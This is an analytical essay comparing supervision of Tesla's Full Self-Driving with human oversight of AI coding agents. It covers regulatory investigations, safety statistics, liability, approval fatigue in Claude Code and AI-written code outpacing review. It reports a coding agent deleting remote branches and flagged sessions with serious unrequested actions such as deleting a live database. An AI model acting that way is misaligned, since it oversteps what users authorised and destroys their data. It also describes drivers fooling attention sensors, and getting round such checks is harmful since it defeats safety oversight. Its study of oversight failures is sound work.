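Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can change lanes, turn at junctions and stop at traffic lights, but the owner must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Drivers in North America began using an early version, FSD Beta, in October 2020. According to Nordhoff and De Winter, Tesla warned them by email that the software might malfunction at the worst possible time, and told them to keep their hands on the wheel and avoid complacency.

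This warning was frank, but owners may give it less weight after watching the car drive every day. Koopman thinks a car that ignores every traffic light may be safer to supervise than one that stops at nearly all of them, because the driver knows to handle every light. Telling owners that the car "might not detect all traffic lights" doesn't help them much, since they don't know which lights it will miss.

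When Nordhoff and De Winter interviewed owners, the car judged attention by sensing hands on the steering wheel, and switched the automation off if the driver seemed inattentive. Some owners said it switched off even while they were supervising. Others fool such sensors with objects attached to the wheel. Cameras that follow the driver's eyes are harder to fool, but Koopman notes that people have worn sunglasses or held a phone above the wheel to seem to be looking ahead.

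Tesla has relaxed its checks on drivers over time. In 2024 it stopped reminding them to touch the wheel as long as a cabin camera showed they were looking at the road. In December 2025 Elon Musk said the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the traffic.

The 2024 change probably reduced drivers' attention only slightly, because drivers in the test-track experiments crashed with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the hazard. Texting is more serious because it is the kind of lapse attention checks are meant to prevent. Koopman points out that a trip can go from normal to fatal within seconds, while a person who has stopped following the road can need tens of seconds to understand what is happening. He wants the opposite change, with the car slowing down when its driver stops paying attention and coming to a safe stop if the driver doesn't respond.

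### The federal investigations

In October 2025 NHTSA, the federal regulator, opened an investigation covering about 2.88 million cars, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The violations include driving through red lights. The agency was examining 62 complaints by December, up from 58 in October, according to *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026).

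Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene. According to regulators, many drivers in the crashes said the car gave no warning before it behaved erratically. Both accounts can be true because a Level 2 system doesn't have to warn the driver. A driver can therefore be fully responsible for a failure and have almost no time to correct it.

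Another NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2024, concerns poor visibility. By the end of the preliminary stage, the agency had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. It then upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles, a step that typically comes before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. In its letter to Tesla of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for more evidence on whether FSD may fail to alert the driver early enough when conditions such as glare or fog degrade its performance.

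An owner can see fog but can't tell how well the car's cameras work in it. Koopman therefore argues that the car should enforce any limit that is a matter of degree, rather than leave the owner to decide when haze is too thick.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars don't show how common the problem is, and an investigation doesn't establish a defect. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's view that limitations in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting, so the true number of crashes may be higher.

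### Tesla's safety figures

Motorhead reports that Tesla promotes FSD as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Critics object that this figure reflects the software and the owner together. Their objection weakens the figure as evidence that the car could drive alone, but not as evidence about the supervised product, because a pedestrian faces the combined risk.

A more serious problem is that owners decide when to use FSD. If they switch it off before a difficult junction, they drive the hardest miles themselves and the software drives the easier ones. Teslas are also newer than the average car.

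The type of road matters too. According to Motorhead, 42% of FSD miles in Tesla's October 2026 report were off the highway, up from 36% in November 2025. But the mix of roads is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference. If city miles were four times as dangerous as highway miles, even drivers who used only highways and drivers who stayed in the city would differ only fourfold in collisions per mile.

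Motorhead argues that FSD is getting worse because collisions have risen faster than miles driven. From January to September, crashes that set off an airbag rose 186% off the highway, to 414, and 160% on highways, to 536, compared with the same months a year earlier. These counts cover all of Tesla's driver assistance, including the older Autopilot, so they can't establish a trend for FSD alone. Motorhead adds that Tesla's own FSD reports show fewer miles per collision. More city driving would explain some of that decline. If collisions are four times as frequent per mile in the city as elsewhere, an increase in the city share of miles from 36% to 42% would raise the overall collision rate by about 9% with no change in the software.

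Outsiders could better judge whether ordinary users can supervise an unfinished system if they could read the crash reports. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes how a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man. According to Tesla's data, its driver assistance was engaged, but the public record is redacted. A month later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the same problem with three more deaths. The software can be engaged during a crash it didn't cause, since another driver may have been at fault or the owner may have overridden it. The redactions make it hard for anyone outside Tesla and the government to tell whether the software was the cause.

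### Are the customers test drivers?

Koopman argues that the similarity between a Level 4 test car and a customer's Level 2 car has become a legal problem, because many state laws regulate only Levels 3 to 5. A company can avoid these laws by keeping a human involved and labelling the system Level 2. Koopman calls this the "Level 2 loophole" and would close it by regulating advanced Level 2 systems that are easy to confuse with robotaxis.

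On this view, customers are doing a test driver's job without the training, briefings and supervision a test driver should get. This fits Tesla's FSD fairly well, since the company uses a modified version of it in its robotaxis and Musk has promised for years that the car will eventually need no driver. In California, a company that employs someone to supervise such software needs a permit, a trained driver and a safety case, while an owner needs only an ordinary driving licence.

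Defenders of the product reply that owners choose it, keep control and supply data that makes it safer. The first two points have some merit. An owner who dislikes the software can switch it off, and keeping control protects against slow, familiar faults, though it offers little protection against a sudden swerve. A Level 2 product can also be good enough as a Level 2 system, just as cruise control isn't an unsafe prototype merely because it can't steer.

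The data are also valuable, because millions of cars meet rare situations that a small test fleet might not see for years. But engineers can collect much of the same information by running the software in shadow mode while the owner drives, so customers don't have to supervise it.

The company's use of customer data also counts against the claim that FSD is an ordinary product. If the company needs customers' takeovers to find out where the software fails, those customers are helping to test it. This is acceptable if the car and its owner together are as safe as an ordinary car and driver, the condition Koopman set for professional testing in 2018.

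### Consent and liability

Pedestrians haven't agreed to share the road with supervised software, but nobody asks them to approve each newly licensed driver either. The public accepts the risks of driving through laws on licences, insurance and alcohol. On this view, selling unfinished software doesn't wrong pedestrians if it leaves them no worse off than ordinary driving does and the public can find out whether that is true.

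Koopman (2023) told Congress in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* that advanced Level 2 systems, which drivers must supervise, were essentially unregulated in the United States, apart from crash reporting and possible recalls in egregious cases. He warned that weak rules would let foreign companies use Americans as "testing guinea pigs", but the same rules apply to American companies. Redacted crash reports make the problem worse, because people can't accept a risk through their legislature if they can't find out how large it is.

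When supervision fails, the manufacturer of a Level 2 system usually says the driver was responsible. Koopman calls this a moral crumple zone because the human absorbs the blame for a fault in the technology, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. He proposes that the law give a "computer driver" the same duty of care as a human driver, with the manufacturer responsible for any breach. If a computer driver ran a red light and hit someone, the victim could sue over the red light, as with a human driver, without having to prove a design defect. He also wants the law to define when the duty passes between the person and the computer.

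Owners might watch less carefully if they knew the company would always pay, which is a reason to divide liability. Courts can already do this. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 death in Florida. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with Autopilot on. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

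Dividing liability gives the owner a reason to watch and the company a reason to build a system that a person can supervise. But a victim benefits only if they can afford a lawsuit and get the car's data.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in steps, such as editing files and running commands. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can decide how much an agent does alone, regardless of its capabilities. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users to approve every file change and command by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a research preview of an alternative in which an automatic check decides which actions may go ahead.

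Anthropic had found that users stopped paying attention to the requests, a problem its engineers called "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of them, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% by August 2026. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were safe, so a high approval rate isn't a failure by itself. Measuring how often users approve dangerous commands requires knowing which commands were dangerous.

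Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, a miss rate of about 86%, three times that of the drivers on the test track. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

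The decline looks like habituation, though the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. None of them was working on their own project, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also ran the study and used the results to justify making the automatic check the default. Even if real users caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would miss more than half.

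The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands and let 116 through. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught six. The commands the check missed were apparently harder for people too, so adding a human after the check would have reduced the share of missed commands only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

Many users don't review commands at all. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

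The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were still monitoring it, and argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, rather than approving every action. This approach is reasonable, but it turns the user from a reviewer into something like a safety driver, who has to notice trouble unprompted. The interruptions are also weak evidence of vigilance. The most common reason was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%), but people also interrupted because it was slow or doing too much (17%), or because they already had enough help (7%).

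Harm can happen even with a person in charge. Anthropic's internal log of mishaps includes a case in which the agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are versions of a program's code stored on a server. Anthropic's engineering post gives an example adapted from the log, in which the user had asked the agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only those on their own computer. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone approved the command.

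There is also evidence of harm in sessions where users approved the actions manually. Anthropic used an AI model to grade the damage in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting data from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Because these were flagged sessions, the percentages don't measure how common such damage is in ordinary use.

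Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that users give more thought to a few important decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

### More code than people can review

Programmers normally submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to use AI to double their output. By April 2026 they had roughly met the target.

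| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of people reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also tripled, the number of such changes grew about ninefold.

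The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This looks more like a lack of time than complacency, though either could lead to a silent approval. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that such volumes can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. It also describes a company, StrongDM, that tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

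He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the fear that less human review quickly leads to broken software. But these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and put no limit on spending, so other companies may see different results.

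### Where cars and code differ

Supervising an AI agent and supervising a self-driving car are most alike in the habits they create. The machine is usually right, so the person starts to agree automatically, and the rare failure looks much like the correct actions before it. Training also matters in both cases. Anthropic has studied whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. These users may be asked to approve a command they can't read, which is harder than supervising a car, because every licensed driver knows what a red light means.

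Unlike a car in the middle of a junction, however, an agent can wait while the user takes ten minutes over a command, searches for what it does or asks a colleague. This removes the problem of reaction time, but more time helps only people who realise that they need it. The testers could also take their time, and they still approved most of the dangerous commands.

Many of an agent's mistakes, unlike a collision, can also be undone. For example, developers can restore an earlier version of a file. In Anthropic's February study, only 0.8% of agents' actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, one or two of every 200 actions would be irreversible. A person could review those carefully if the software identified them correctly and kept them separate from the rest.

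A safety driver has less to check than someone reviewing code written by AI agents. The driver travels in the car and can watch what it does as it happens. Agents can produce code much faster than anyone can read it, and a company can run many of them at once. Even a perfectly attentive reviewer would then have to leave most of the work unread or slow the agents down until people could keep up.
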